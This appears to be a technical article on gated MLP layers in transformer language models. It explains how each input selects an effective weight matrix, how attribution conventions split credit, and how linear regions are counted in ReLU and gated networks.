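# Gated activations in transformer MLPs as the selection of a subnetwork for each input

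## What a gated MLP layer computes

A gated MLP is a neural network layer that computes two linear projections of its input, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the two results element by element. Most current large language models have one in every block. The activated projection is called the gate. Where the gate is close to zero, the product is too, and the weights attached to that element have almost no effect on the output. Which elements are close to zero varies with the input, so the layer can be viewed as a large set of weights from which each input selects a subnetwork. Whether this view is accurate, and whether it helps in analyzing a trained model, depends first on the layer's arithmetic.

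### The MLP inside a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Many papers call the MLP layer a "feed-forward network".

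Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the original token embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and describe layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it through linear projections. Below, x stands for the MLP's input at one position, which is the residual stream after attention, usually rescaled by a normalization step.

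The plain MLP has two matrices:

MLP(x) = W_out a(W_in x)

W_in maps x to a longer hidden vector, typically four times as long. The activation function a acts on each hidden number separately, and W_out maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Without the activation function, the two matrices could be multiplied into one and the layer would be linear. The original transformer used ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A common replacement is GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), a smoothed ReLU in which Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A neuron is one hidden number together with the row of W_in used to compute it and the column of W_out that it scales.

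### From the GLU to SwiGLU

The gated linear unit, or GLU, comes from *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a language model that uses convolutions in place of attention. A GLU multiplies one linear projection of the input by the sigmoid of another, where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and 1. Dauphin and colleagues already described this as selection, writing that the gates let the model "select which words or features are relevant for predicting the next word". They also pointed out that ReLU is a simplified gate. It multiplies z by 1 if z is positive and by 0 otherwise, so z is both the value being gated and the number that sets the gate.

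Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, moved the idea into the transformer's MLP, dropped the bias terms and tried other activation functions in place of the sigmoid. In the notation used from here on, every layer of this family computes

W_down(a(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The members differ only in a:

- GLU: sigmoid(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x
- Bilinear: W_gate x ⊙ W_up x, with no activation function
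- ReGLU: ReLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x
- GEGLU: GELU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x
- SwiGLU: SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x

The gate value is a fraction between 0 and 1 only in the original GLU. In ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU it has no upper limit, so the gate can also amplify the value it multiplies. The bilinear layer has nothing that resembles a switch, which makes it a useful control.

Gating adds a third matrix, which gives each neuron more weights, so a gated layer needs fewer neurons than a plain one to have the same total number of weights. Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third to make the comparison fair. With 768 numbers per token, a plain MLP with 3,072 neurons has 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, about 4.7 million, and a gated MLP with 2,048 neurons has 3 × 768 × 2,048, exactly the same number. The two-thirds width has since become a common convention for SwiGLU layers.

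### The shape of SiLU

SwiGLU owes its name to Swish, another name for the function that *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls SiLU:

SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z)

SiLU(z) is nearly z for large positive z, where the sigmoid is nearly 1, and nearly 0 for large negative z, so it is practically ReLU far from zero. The two differ near zero. SiLU is negative for every negative input, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28 and rising back towards zero as z decreases further. A "closed" SwiGLU gate therefore lets a little of the signal through, with its sign reversed.

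ReLU, GELU and SiLU have a common form, which *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) spells out: each is the input z times a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. For ReLU the factor is a step, for GELU it is Φ(z), and for SiLU it is the sigmoid. Put this into SwiGLU and the hidden number becomes

sigmoid(g) · g · u

where g is the gate pre-activation and u is the up value, the entry of W_up x that the gate multiplies. So a SwiGLU neuron contains a soft switch, sigmoid(g), and also a plain product of two linear measurements, g·u.

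Multiplying by the gate changes how a neuron's output scales with its input. As an input is scaled up along a fixed direction, the output of an active GELU neuron grows in proportion to the scale, while that of a SwiGLU neuron with an open gate grows with its square. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) uses this difference to show that no SwiGLU neuron without biases can reproduce a GELU neuron exactly. For the two to match on all inputs, the squared term would have to be zero in every direction that opens the gate. This happens only if the gate weights or the up weights are all zero, in which case the neuron always outputs zero. Converting a GELU model into a SwiGLU model therefore requires retraining the layers.

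### One neuron, three vectors

Matrices hide the individual neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it by three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide. In the terms used here they are the gate vector (the neuron's row of W_gate), the up vector (its row of W_up) and the down vector (its column of W_down). On an input x the neuron works as follows:

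1. The dot product of the gate vector with x gives the gate pre-activation.
2. The activation function turns that into the gate value.
3. The dot product of the up vector with x gives the up value.
4. Gate value times up value is the neuron activation.
5. The neuron adds its down vector, scaled by the neuron activation, to the residual stream.

The layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all neurons. If we fix every gate at its value for a given input, the remaining steps are linear, so the layer reduces to a single matrix, the effective matrix for that input.

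A SwiGLU neuron with gate pre-activation 3 and up value −2 has an activation of about −5.7, because SiLU(3) is about 2.86. The neuron therefore subtracts 5.7 times its down vector from the residual stream. If the gate pre-activation changes to −4 and the up value stays at −2, the gate's output becomes SiLU(−4), or about −0.07. The activation is then about 0.14, so the neuron's contribution is about 40 times smaller in magnitude.

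A ReLU neuron has one input vector, and a single dot product determines both whether the neuron is active and how strongly. Its activation is never negative, so it can only add its output vector. A gated neuron can add or subtract its down vector, and when the gate is open, the sign of the up value determines which. Flipping the signs of both the up vector and the down vector therefore leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, a fact Gerstner and Schütze use to simplify their analysis. The sign of an up vector has no meaning by itself, but the sign of a gate vector does because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

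### Terms from interpretability research

Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computation. Its researchers have long disagreed about whether neurons are the right units to study. Three of the field's terms recur below.

Circuit analysis is the search for a small set of model components and connections that accounts for one behavior, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a candidate circuit by replacing every component outside it with that component's average value over a dataset and measuring how much of the behavior remains.

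A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of cases like this, much of the field came to believe that single neurons are poor units of analysis. Cammarata now rejects that view, as do Arora and colleagues.

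A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features, which are learned directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can then build circuits out of features instead of neurons, but the approximation leaves an error that the features don't account for.

### Why gated layers replaced plain ones

Gated layers were adopted for their measured performance, without a theory to explain it. Shazeer trained eight versions of one encoder-decoder transformer, matched in parameter count and computation, to fill in missing stretches of text, and then fine-tuned each on language-understanding tasks. The table gives each version's log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), and its average score on SuperGLUE, a suite of such tasks (higher is better).

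| MLP layer | Log-perplexity | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 72.76 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 72.98 |
| Swish (SiLU) | 1.683 | 72.40 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 73.66 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 73.96 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 74.56 |

Every gated version beats every plain one in both columns. Shazeer calls the fine-tuning results noisy, so the SuperGLUE margins deserve some caution. Each model was fine-tuned once, and earlier work on the same architecture found a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs. The gap between ReLU (72.76) and GLU (73.95) is nearly three times that, but most differences among the gated versions are too small to rank them.

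The bilinear layer cannot shut a neuron off over any range of inputs, yet its log-perplexity is better than the sigmoid GLU's and almost level with ReGLU's. Much of the benefit in this experiment seems to come from multiplying two projections, whether or not either of them acts as a switch. Dauphin and colleagues had found that the sigmoid mattered more in their convolutional models. On a corpus of about a billion words, bilinear layers reached a perplexity of 61, and GLUs lowered that by about 20 points.

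A year after Shazeer's test, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran a broader one in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They re-implemented dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, held hyperparameters constant, and found that gating helped but most of the changes did not. In the main experiment, the final pre-training loss fell from 1.838 for the ReLU baseline to 1.792 for GEGLU and 1.789 for SwiGLU. In a version that used learned position embeddings instead, it fell from 1.865 for ReLU to 1.807 for GEGLU. All of these models had 223 million parameters, and the gated ones trained at about the same speed as the baseline. Replacing ReLU with GELU without adding a gate left the main experiment's loss at 1.838, so the smoother curve does not explain the gain.

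The replication was not fully independent. Shazeer was a co-author, and Narang and colleagues observed that the changes that worked were often minor or had originated in the codebase they were using. Later adoption is better evidence that the gain holds in other settings. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models use GEGLU.

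Shazeer offered no explanation for any of this and credited "divine benevolence". In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of training inputs that measures how much the two inputs pull the weights in the same direction. The table's condition number is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and gradient descent may need more steps when this ratio is larger. In a two-layer network, gating multiplies each entry by approximately the dot product of the two inputs divided by the input dimension d. This factor is small for inputs that have little in common, so they interfere less with each other during training. With n random Gaussian inputs, the condition number scales as n/d for ReLU and as n/d² for ReGLU.

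The derivation assumes very wide networks and does not shrink the gated layer to offset the parameters added by its third matrix. In two larger models, GPT-2 and an image transformer, the measured condition number did fall when gated layers replaced plain ones. Lyu and colleagues also found that, at equal training loss, gated and plain models had about the same gap between training and test loss, which suggests that gating speeds up fitting but otherwise does little for generalization.

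This explanation concerns training and doesn't determine whether a trained layer selects a subnetwork for each input. The extra factor in the kernel comes from averaging over the random up vectors, so it would appear even if no gate ever closed. All of a gated layer's advantage could come from better conditioning, and the trained layer could still apply very different weights to different inputs.

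## The effective weight matrix that each input selects

Comparing the weights that a gated layer applies to two inputs requires an expression for those weights. Two lines of algebra give one that is exact for every gated MLP without bias terms, trained or untrained.

Give neuron i a gate vector wᵢ, an up vector vᵢ and a down vector dᵢ. The layer's output is the sum of what its neurons write:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ a(wᵢ·x) (vᵢ·x) dᵢ

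The number vᵢ·x times the vector dᵢ is the same as the matrix dᵢvᵢᵀ times x. Taking x outside the sum gives

MLP(x) = M(x)x, where M(x) = Σᵢ a(wᵢ·x) dᵢvᵢᵀ

The effective matrix M(x) is a sum of pieces dᵢvᵢᵀ, one per neuron, each multiplied by its neuron's gate value. Each piece has rank one, so it depends only on the part of the input along vᵢ, and its output lies along dᵢ. The pieces are fixed after training, but the gate values depend on the input, and a gate value of zero removes its piece from the sum.

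The rank of M(x) cannot exceed the number of nonzero gates. If the input to a ReGLU layer has 768 numbers per token and 500 gates are open, at least 268 independent directions of the input can affect the output only through the gates. Each input selects which up and down vectors the layer uses, but all the gate vectors stay in use, because the layer has to compute every gate pre-activation to determine which gates are closed.

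### A layer with three neurons

Take a ReGLU layer with two inputs, two outputs and these weights:

| Neuron | Gate vector | Up vector | Down vector | Gate value at (2, 1) | Gate value at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

At x = (2, 1), neuron 3 has a gate pre-activation of −1, so its gate is closed and its piece adds nothing to M. The other two pieces sum to M = 2·[[1, 1], [0, 0]] + 1·[[0, 0], [2, 0]] = [[2, 2], [2, 0]]. Multiplying M by x gives the output (6, 4).

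At x = (1, 3) all three gates are open, so the effective matrix is [[1, 3], [6, 2]] and the output is (10, 12). Applying the first input's matrix to this input would give the wrong output, (8, 2).

Two inputs can also open the same gates and still get different matrices, because the gate pattern determines only which pieces are present, and the gate values scale them. Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) leaves neurons 1 and 2 open and neuron 3 closed, but it doubles both gate values, so M becomes [[4, 4], [4, 0]] and the output grows fourfold to (24, 16).

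With SiLU in place of ReLU, the gate values at (2, 1) are about 1.76, 0.73 and −0.27, and the output is about (5.02, 2.66). Most of the gap from (6, 4) arises because SiLU is smaller than ReLU at 2 and at 1. The rest comes from neuron 3, whose gate is now negative instead of zero. It subtracts 0.27 from each output, which lowers the first by about 5% and the second by about 9%. All three neurons still contribute to M(x), so calling it a subnetwork under SwiGLU requires choosing to ignore small coefficients.

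### Why the derivative is a different matrix

It is tempting to read M(x) as the layer's sensitivity to its input. The sensitivity is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, and it has a second term because moving x also moves the gates:

J(x) = Σᵢ a(wᵢ·x) dᵢvᵢᵀ + Σᵢ a′(wᵢ·x) (vᵢ·x) dᵢwᵢᵀ

The first sum is M(x). The second contains the gate vectors, which affect M(x) only through its coefficients. In the ReGLU example at (2, 1), the second sum is [[3, 0], [0, 4]], so the Jacobian is [[5, 2], [2, 4]]. Multiplying the Jacobian by x gives (12, 8), twice the output.

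The doubling causes a problem for attribution, which divides an output among the inputs that produced it. A common method multiplies each input by its derivative, and its users want the resulting shares to add up to the output. For a product of two linear functions, the shares add up to twice the output. Arora and colleagues correct for this in their neuron-level attribution method by halving the gradient wherever it passes through a gated MLP. Without the correction, each gated MLP on a path doubles the path's score, so the score for a path through ten of them would be 1,024 times too large.

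SwiGLU needs one more step before halving works. Because SiLU is curved, multiplying SwiGLU's Jacobian by the input does not give exactly twice the output. At the input (2, 1), the result is about (11.49, 6.29), which is 2.29 times the first output and 2.37 times the second. Arora and colleagues therefore first hold the sigmoid inside SiLU constant, which leaves a plain product, and then halve the resulting Jacobian.

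*MambaLRP* (2024) had made the same correction for Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a recurrent computation and multiplies the result by a SiLU gate. It treats half of the product as a constant, which removes what it calls a "spurious doubling". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses a different rule for products, which gives all the credit to the value and none to the gate. Differentiating with the gate held constant implements this rule and, for a gated MLP, gives M(x).

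The shares add up correctly under both conventions, and also under a third that holds the up values constant and lets the gates vary. The second output in the example shows how much the conventions differ. Near (2, 1), this output equals 2·x₁·x₂, because neuron 2's gate value is x₂ and its up value is 2x₁. At (2, 1), the output is 4.

| Held constant | Matrix at (2, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
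|---|---|---|---|
| Gate values | [[2, 2], [2, 0]] | 4 | 0 |
| Up values | [[3, 0], [0, 4]] | 0 | 4 |
| Half of each product | [[2.5, 1], [1, 2]] | 2 | 2 |

All three matrices turn (2, 1) into (6, 4). Asking which input "really" produced the 4 is like asking whether a rectangle owes its area to its width or its height. M(x) has a zero where x₂ meets the second output, although doubling x₂ would double that output. (Neuron 3 would still be closed, just.)

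Reproducing the output is a weak test of an effective matrix. Adding any matrix that sends x to zero leaves the output unchanged, and for any function that is zero at the origin, some matrix reproduces its output at a given input. The reason to prefer M(x) is that it is built from fixed pieces of the trained weights, with one coefficient per neuron. That construction depends on treating one factor as the gate and the other as the value being gated, and the architecture doesn't always determine which is which.

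### Bilinear layers, where either factor can be the gate

The bilinear layer is the simplest case of the problem. Interpretability researchers began studying it because it is far easier to analyze than other MLPs. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, starts from a view close to the subnetwork reading. In a plain ReLU layer, the hidden vector equals W_in x multiplied entry by entry by a list of ones and zeros. Sharkey calls this list the modifier vector and describes it as selecting output features from those the weights can produce.

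Sharkey points out that this picture is circular, because we must run the layer to learn which entries of the modifier vector are one. The vector therefore restates the nonlinear computation without explaining it. In a bilinear layer, the modifier vector is W_gate x, which is linear in x. If the input is a sum of features, each feature contributes separately to the modifier vector, and the layer's output is a sum of interactions between pairs of features. In a ReLU layer, whether one feature passes through the ReLU can depend on all the others.

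Sharkey describes one side of the product as modifying the other, but the algebra is indifferent to the choice. Swap W_gate and W_up and nothing changes. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, make this explicit. They write a bilinear neuron's activation as

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

and call wvᵀ its interaction matrix. Because x appears on both sides, only the symmetric part of the matrix, ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), affects the result. The symmetric part is the same whichever vector comes first, and it no longer records which one was the gate. The activation also equals a difference of two squares,

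¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

in which neither w nor v appears alone. If the three-neuron layer above were bilinear, neuron 3 would contribute −1 to each output at (2, 1), giving (5, 3). Its negative gate would subtract where a ReGLU gate would delete.

Since no activation function intervenes, the method of Pearce and colleagues can analyze such a layer without running it on any data. Choose an output direction, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5 in an image classifier. Adding up the neurons' interaction matrices, each weighted by how much the neuron contributes in that direction, gives one symmetric matrix Q. Its eigenvectors eⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ split the output into separate terms:

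xᵀQx = Σⱼ λⱼ(eⱼ·x)²

In handwritten digit classifiers, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits.

Pearce and colleagues trained transformer language models with bilinear MLPs and used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful output directions. One example, which they selected by hand from a six-layer model trained on simple stories, is a circuit that handles negated sentiment. Its output feature responds strongly only when a word such as "not" and a sentiment feature are present together. Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, capture most of this behavior. A sentiment feature by itself activates both about equally, so their effects cancel, while adding a negation feature makes the effects unequal. An approximation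 from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The weights are consistent with describing the circuit either as negation gating sentiment or as sentiment gating negation.

Across a random range of features in models of 6, 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors usually gave a correlation above 0.75 on active inputs. The correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. The method therefore still needs data to find its output directions in deep models, and an eigenvector is not guaranteed to correspond to a single concept.

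Removing the activation function from SwiGLU leaves a bilinear layer. The resulting drop in performance helps show whether bilinear layers can replace SwiGLU and how much the switch contributes. In transformers with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues found a final loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336, respectively.

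They also removed the switch from an existing model. The function z·sigmoid(βz) is SiLU when β = 1 and the straight line z/2 when β = 0. Starting from TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, they lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training and then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained on the same data with its gates intact, and the gap was still shrinking. This was a single run with one schedule, and the weights could adapt as the switch disappeared. It shows that a trained model can learn to work without closed gates with only a small increase in loss, but the original model could still have been using them.

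Later work has mostly tried to keep the analysis without the drawbacks of an unusual architecture. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) approximates a trained network's MLPs, including gated ones, with polynomials, without modifying the network. The quadratic approximations have interaction matrices of the kind Pearce and colleagues decompose. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function for gated layers, designed to match SwiGLU's performance and data efficiency while preserving the bilinear weight structure.

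*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that ReLU networks tangle their representations, so that editing weights to suppress one behavior risks damaging others. It studies bilinear layers as a remedy. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) combines bilinear MLPs with a bilinear form of attention and compares whole networks through their weight tensors. A deep network's tensor would be too large to write out, but it breaks down into smaller tensors, layer by layer. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive works on interpretability, one of them by Pearce and colleagues, and finds that only tokenization is less developed.

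### Two places to put the switch in SwiGLU

Only one of SwiGLU's two projections passes through SiLU, so they cannot be swapped, but there is still a choice of what to treat as the switch. The neuron's activation is sigmoid(g)·g·u, where g is the gate pre-activation and u is the up value. The switch can be the whole SiLU output, sigmoid(g)·g, acting on the linear value u, or just sigmoid(g), acting on the quadratic value g·u.

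The SiLU definition gives the effective matrix M(x). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), an attribution method, uses this definition and calls the SiLU output the neuron's "activation" and the up value its "content". Arora and colleagues use the sigmoid definition when they hold the sigmoid constant. This leaves a bilinear layer with an input-dependent coefficient for each neuron, so each input selects a set of interaction matrices instead of a single effective matrix.

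Neuron 3 in the example contributes −0.27 to each output at (2, 1) under both definitions, but the gate and the value have different signs. With SiLU as the switch, the gate is −0.27 and the value is 1, while with the sigmoid, the gate is 0.27 and the value is −1. The disagreement is sharpest at g = 0, where SiLU is zero and removes the neuron from M(x), but the sigmoid is one half and the value it multiplies is zero. Researchers who use different definitions can therefore count different numbers of open gates for the same layer and input.

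Defining the switch as SiLU(g) rather than the sigmoid better supports the claim that an input selects a weight matrix, because only that definition leaves a linear map when the switch is held fixed. But SiLU(g) has no upper limit, so it also carries a measurement of the input, and any analysis of M(x) that holds SiLU(g) fixed misses that measurement. The sigmoid is closer to an ordinary switch, but the function it switches is nonlinear.

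### A whole language model as one linear map

Nothing restricts the trick to MLPs. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies it to every nonlinear step of a transformer, so that for one particular text the whole model becomes a set of matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden freezes three things at the values they take on that text:

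- In each gated MLP, the activated gate. Golden's first version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes this out for SwiGLU: the whole SiLU output becomes a constant and the up projection stays variable.
- In each attention layer, the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from the others. The vectors being averaged stay variable.
- In each normalization step, the number that divides the vector. The vector itself stays variable.

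Golden then marks the frozen quantities as constants, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and computes the Jacobian by automatic differentiation. Because the remaining computation is linear in the input, this "detached Jacobian" is the effective matrix of the whole model. Freezing only the sigmoid would have left a product of two input-dependent terms in every MLP, and the doubling would have returned. The construction also requires linear layers without bias terms, which many open models use.

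In double precision, the relative error of the reconstruction is below 10⁻¹³. The first version reported about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, gives a result far from the true output. Golden demonstrates the method on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, among others. The small reconstruction error confirms that the software froze the right quantities, but it reveals little about the models, since the identity guarantees an exact match whether or not the weights are trained.

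Golden measures the stable rank of the effective weight matrices, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, although each matrix has thousands of rows. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the leading output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "first". The leading input directions correspond to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", mixed with words that have no clear connection to the text. When Golden repeats the analysis at each layer, the words become intelligible only in the later layers.

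If one direction dominates a matrix, almost anything the matrix multiplies comes out along that direction. The direction therefore has to resemble the prediction, which makes the output words less surprising. The same effect may explain Golden's steering experiment, which takes the matrix that an intermediate layer computes for "The Golden Gate" and applies it to a different text. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden calls these pilot results and shows one example for each of three models.

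*TensorLens* (2026) similarly represents the entire transformer as one input-dependent linear operator. This operator is a four-dimensional array that links every number at every input position to every number at every output position. Researchers often inspect attention maps, and *TensorLens* is intended to replace these with maps that also account for the MLPs and normalization.

Each of these operators is specific to the input that produced it. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear and warns that a short distance away the matrix will be extremely different. The three-neuron ReGLU layer shows why. Moving the input from (2, 1) to (2, 1.2) opens and closes no gates, but the matrix from (2, 1) predicts an output of (6.4, 4) when the true output is (6.4, 4.8). The second component is off by 0.8 because neuron 2's gate value rose from 1 to 1.2, while the frozen matrix kept it at 1. The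 full Jacobian accounts for changes in the gate values and predicts the change in output correctly.

Golden replies that whether the matrix stays valid near the input matters less for language models, because their inputs are sequences of tokens and most points near an embedding correspond to no token. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe a single prediction. However, replacing one word with another changes gates, attention weights and normalization factors together, and the original matrix can't be used to predict those changes. Circuit analysis relies on such comparisons. Arora and colleagues replace part of a model with its average activation to see how the output changes, and the gates in later layers respond to the replacement. A matrix with its gates frozen at the original input omits that response.

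## Linear regions in ReLU networks and in gated ones

Each of Golden's matrices describes a single input. In a plain ReLU network, one effective matrix applies exactly to every input in a region and changes only where a neuron switches on or off. Theorists have counted these regions since at least 2013. Their results make the idea of a selected subnetwork precise for ReLU networks, but only partly for gated ones.

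### One pattern, one affine map

The activation pattern of a ReLU layer is the list that Sharkey calls the modifier vector, with a 1 for every neuron whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, put this list on the diagonal of a matrix D(x) and write a network with one hidden layer as

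f(x) = W_out D(x)(W_in x + b) + c

The biases b and c are constant vectors that the two layers add. Once we fix the pattern, f is affine, meaning it is one matrix times x plus one constant vector. Each zero in the pattern deletes a row of W_in and the matching column of W_out. In a deeper network, every hidden layer has its own D, and once all the patterns are fixed, the layers still compose into a single affine map.

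A neuron switches on or off where its pre-activation is zero. This boundary is a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Together, a layer's hyperplanes divide the input space into pieces, and the pattern of active neurons is constant within each piece. Each piece is the set of solutions to a system of linear inequalities, one per neuron, so it is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two inputs in the piece stays inside it.

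Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, turn this into a procedure that runs the network on an input, records the activation pattern, multiplies the matrices that the pattern leaves in place, and collects the inequalities that bound the region where the result is valid. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe each piece as a "fully linear subnetwork", which leaves open whether the pieces carry meaning.

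*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) points out that researchers often conflate activation regions with linear regions. An activation region is a set of inputs with the same activation pattern. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes the same affine function, and it can contain several activation regions. For example, if a whole layer is off, the output no longer depends on the layers before it, so activation regions that differ only in those earlier layers merge into one linear region. With typical weights such mergers are uncommon, so the two kinds of region are close in number.

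### Counting the regions of one layer

Three lines in the plane make seven regions, provided that no two are parallel and the three don't meet at one point. To see why, add the lines one at a time. A new line crosses each of the m existing lines once. The crossings divide it into m + 1 segments, and each segment splits one region in two, so the count runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. In n dimensions, m hyperplanes in general position (without coincidences of this sort) make

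C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m. If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the sum is 2^m and every pattern occurs. If it has many more neurons than inputs, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!, far below 2^m.

Gated MLPs usually have no biases, so all their hyperplanes pass through the origin. Three lines through one point make only six regions. *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks* (2021) gives the general count for this case too:

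2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

With m = 3 and n = 2 this is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. The regions are now cones, so a region containing x also contains every positive multiple of x.

### How much depth adds

The boundaries set by a second layer are flat in the space of first-layer outputs. In the input space, they bend wherever they cross a first-layer boundary, and bent boundaries can divide the space into far more regions than flat ones.

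Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the gain as folding. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of x, which lays the negative half of the number line over the positive half. Any boundary that the next layer draws on the folded line then appears twice on the original one. A layer can fold a line p times with p neurons, and over several layers the folds multiply. For n inputs and L hidden layers of width w, where w is at least n, suitable weights give at least

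⌊w/n⌋^(n(L−1)) × [C(w, 0) + … + C(w, n)]

linear regions, where ⌊w/n⌋ is w/n rounded down. The count can never exceed 2^N, the number of on-off patterns for N neurons in total.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that a ReLU network with N neurons, n input dimensions, and random weights and biases has on average at most (TN)ⁿ/n! activation regions per unit volume of input space, when N is at least n. The constant T depends on how large the gradients are and how tightly the biases cluster, and the number of layers does not appear in the formula. For depth to create many regions, a neuron's pre-activation would have to cross its threshold repeatedly as the input moves along a line, switching the neuron on and off. Random weights seldom produce this behavior, and gradient descent does not seem to learn it easily.

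One of their test networks had two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For that size, the various counts are:

| Count | Regions |
|---|---|
| Upper limit, 2^96 | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Construction by Montúfar and colleagues | at least 34,668,544 |
| A single layer of 96 neurons in general position | 4,657 |
| Hanin and Rolnick's network before training | about 4,608 |

Hanin and Rolnick then trained this network to memorize random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose by only a small constant factor. In networks that learned to classify handwritten digits, the number of regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space barely changed.

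These were small, fully connected networks, and nothing guarantees that T stays bounded during training, so the result may not hold for large trained models. Even "few" regions can still be a large number, because N is raised to the power of the input dimension. But Sattelberg and colleagues could cluster the regions of digit classifiers and keep much of the accuracy, so even the true count can overstate a network's complexity. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions* (2023) instead constrains the weights so that the network has exponentially many regions from the start of training.

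### Which patterns occur

Each region of a layer has its own pattern of open and closed gates, but some possible patterns occur in no region, as *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) notes. The three-neuron example layer has gate vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and only six of its eight possible patterns occur. If 1 stands for an open gate, the missing patterns are 101 and 010. The pattern 101 would require x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ > x₁, which is impossible. Its complement, 010, is also missing because replacing x by −x reverses every gate, so the patterns of a bias-free layer come in complementary pairs.

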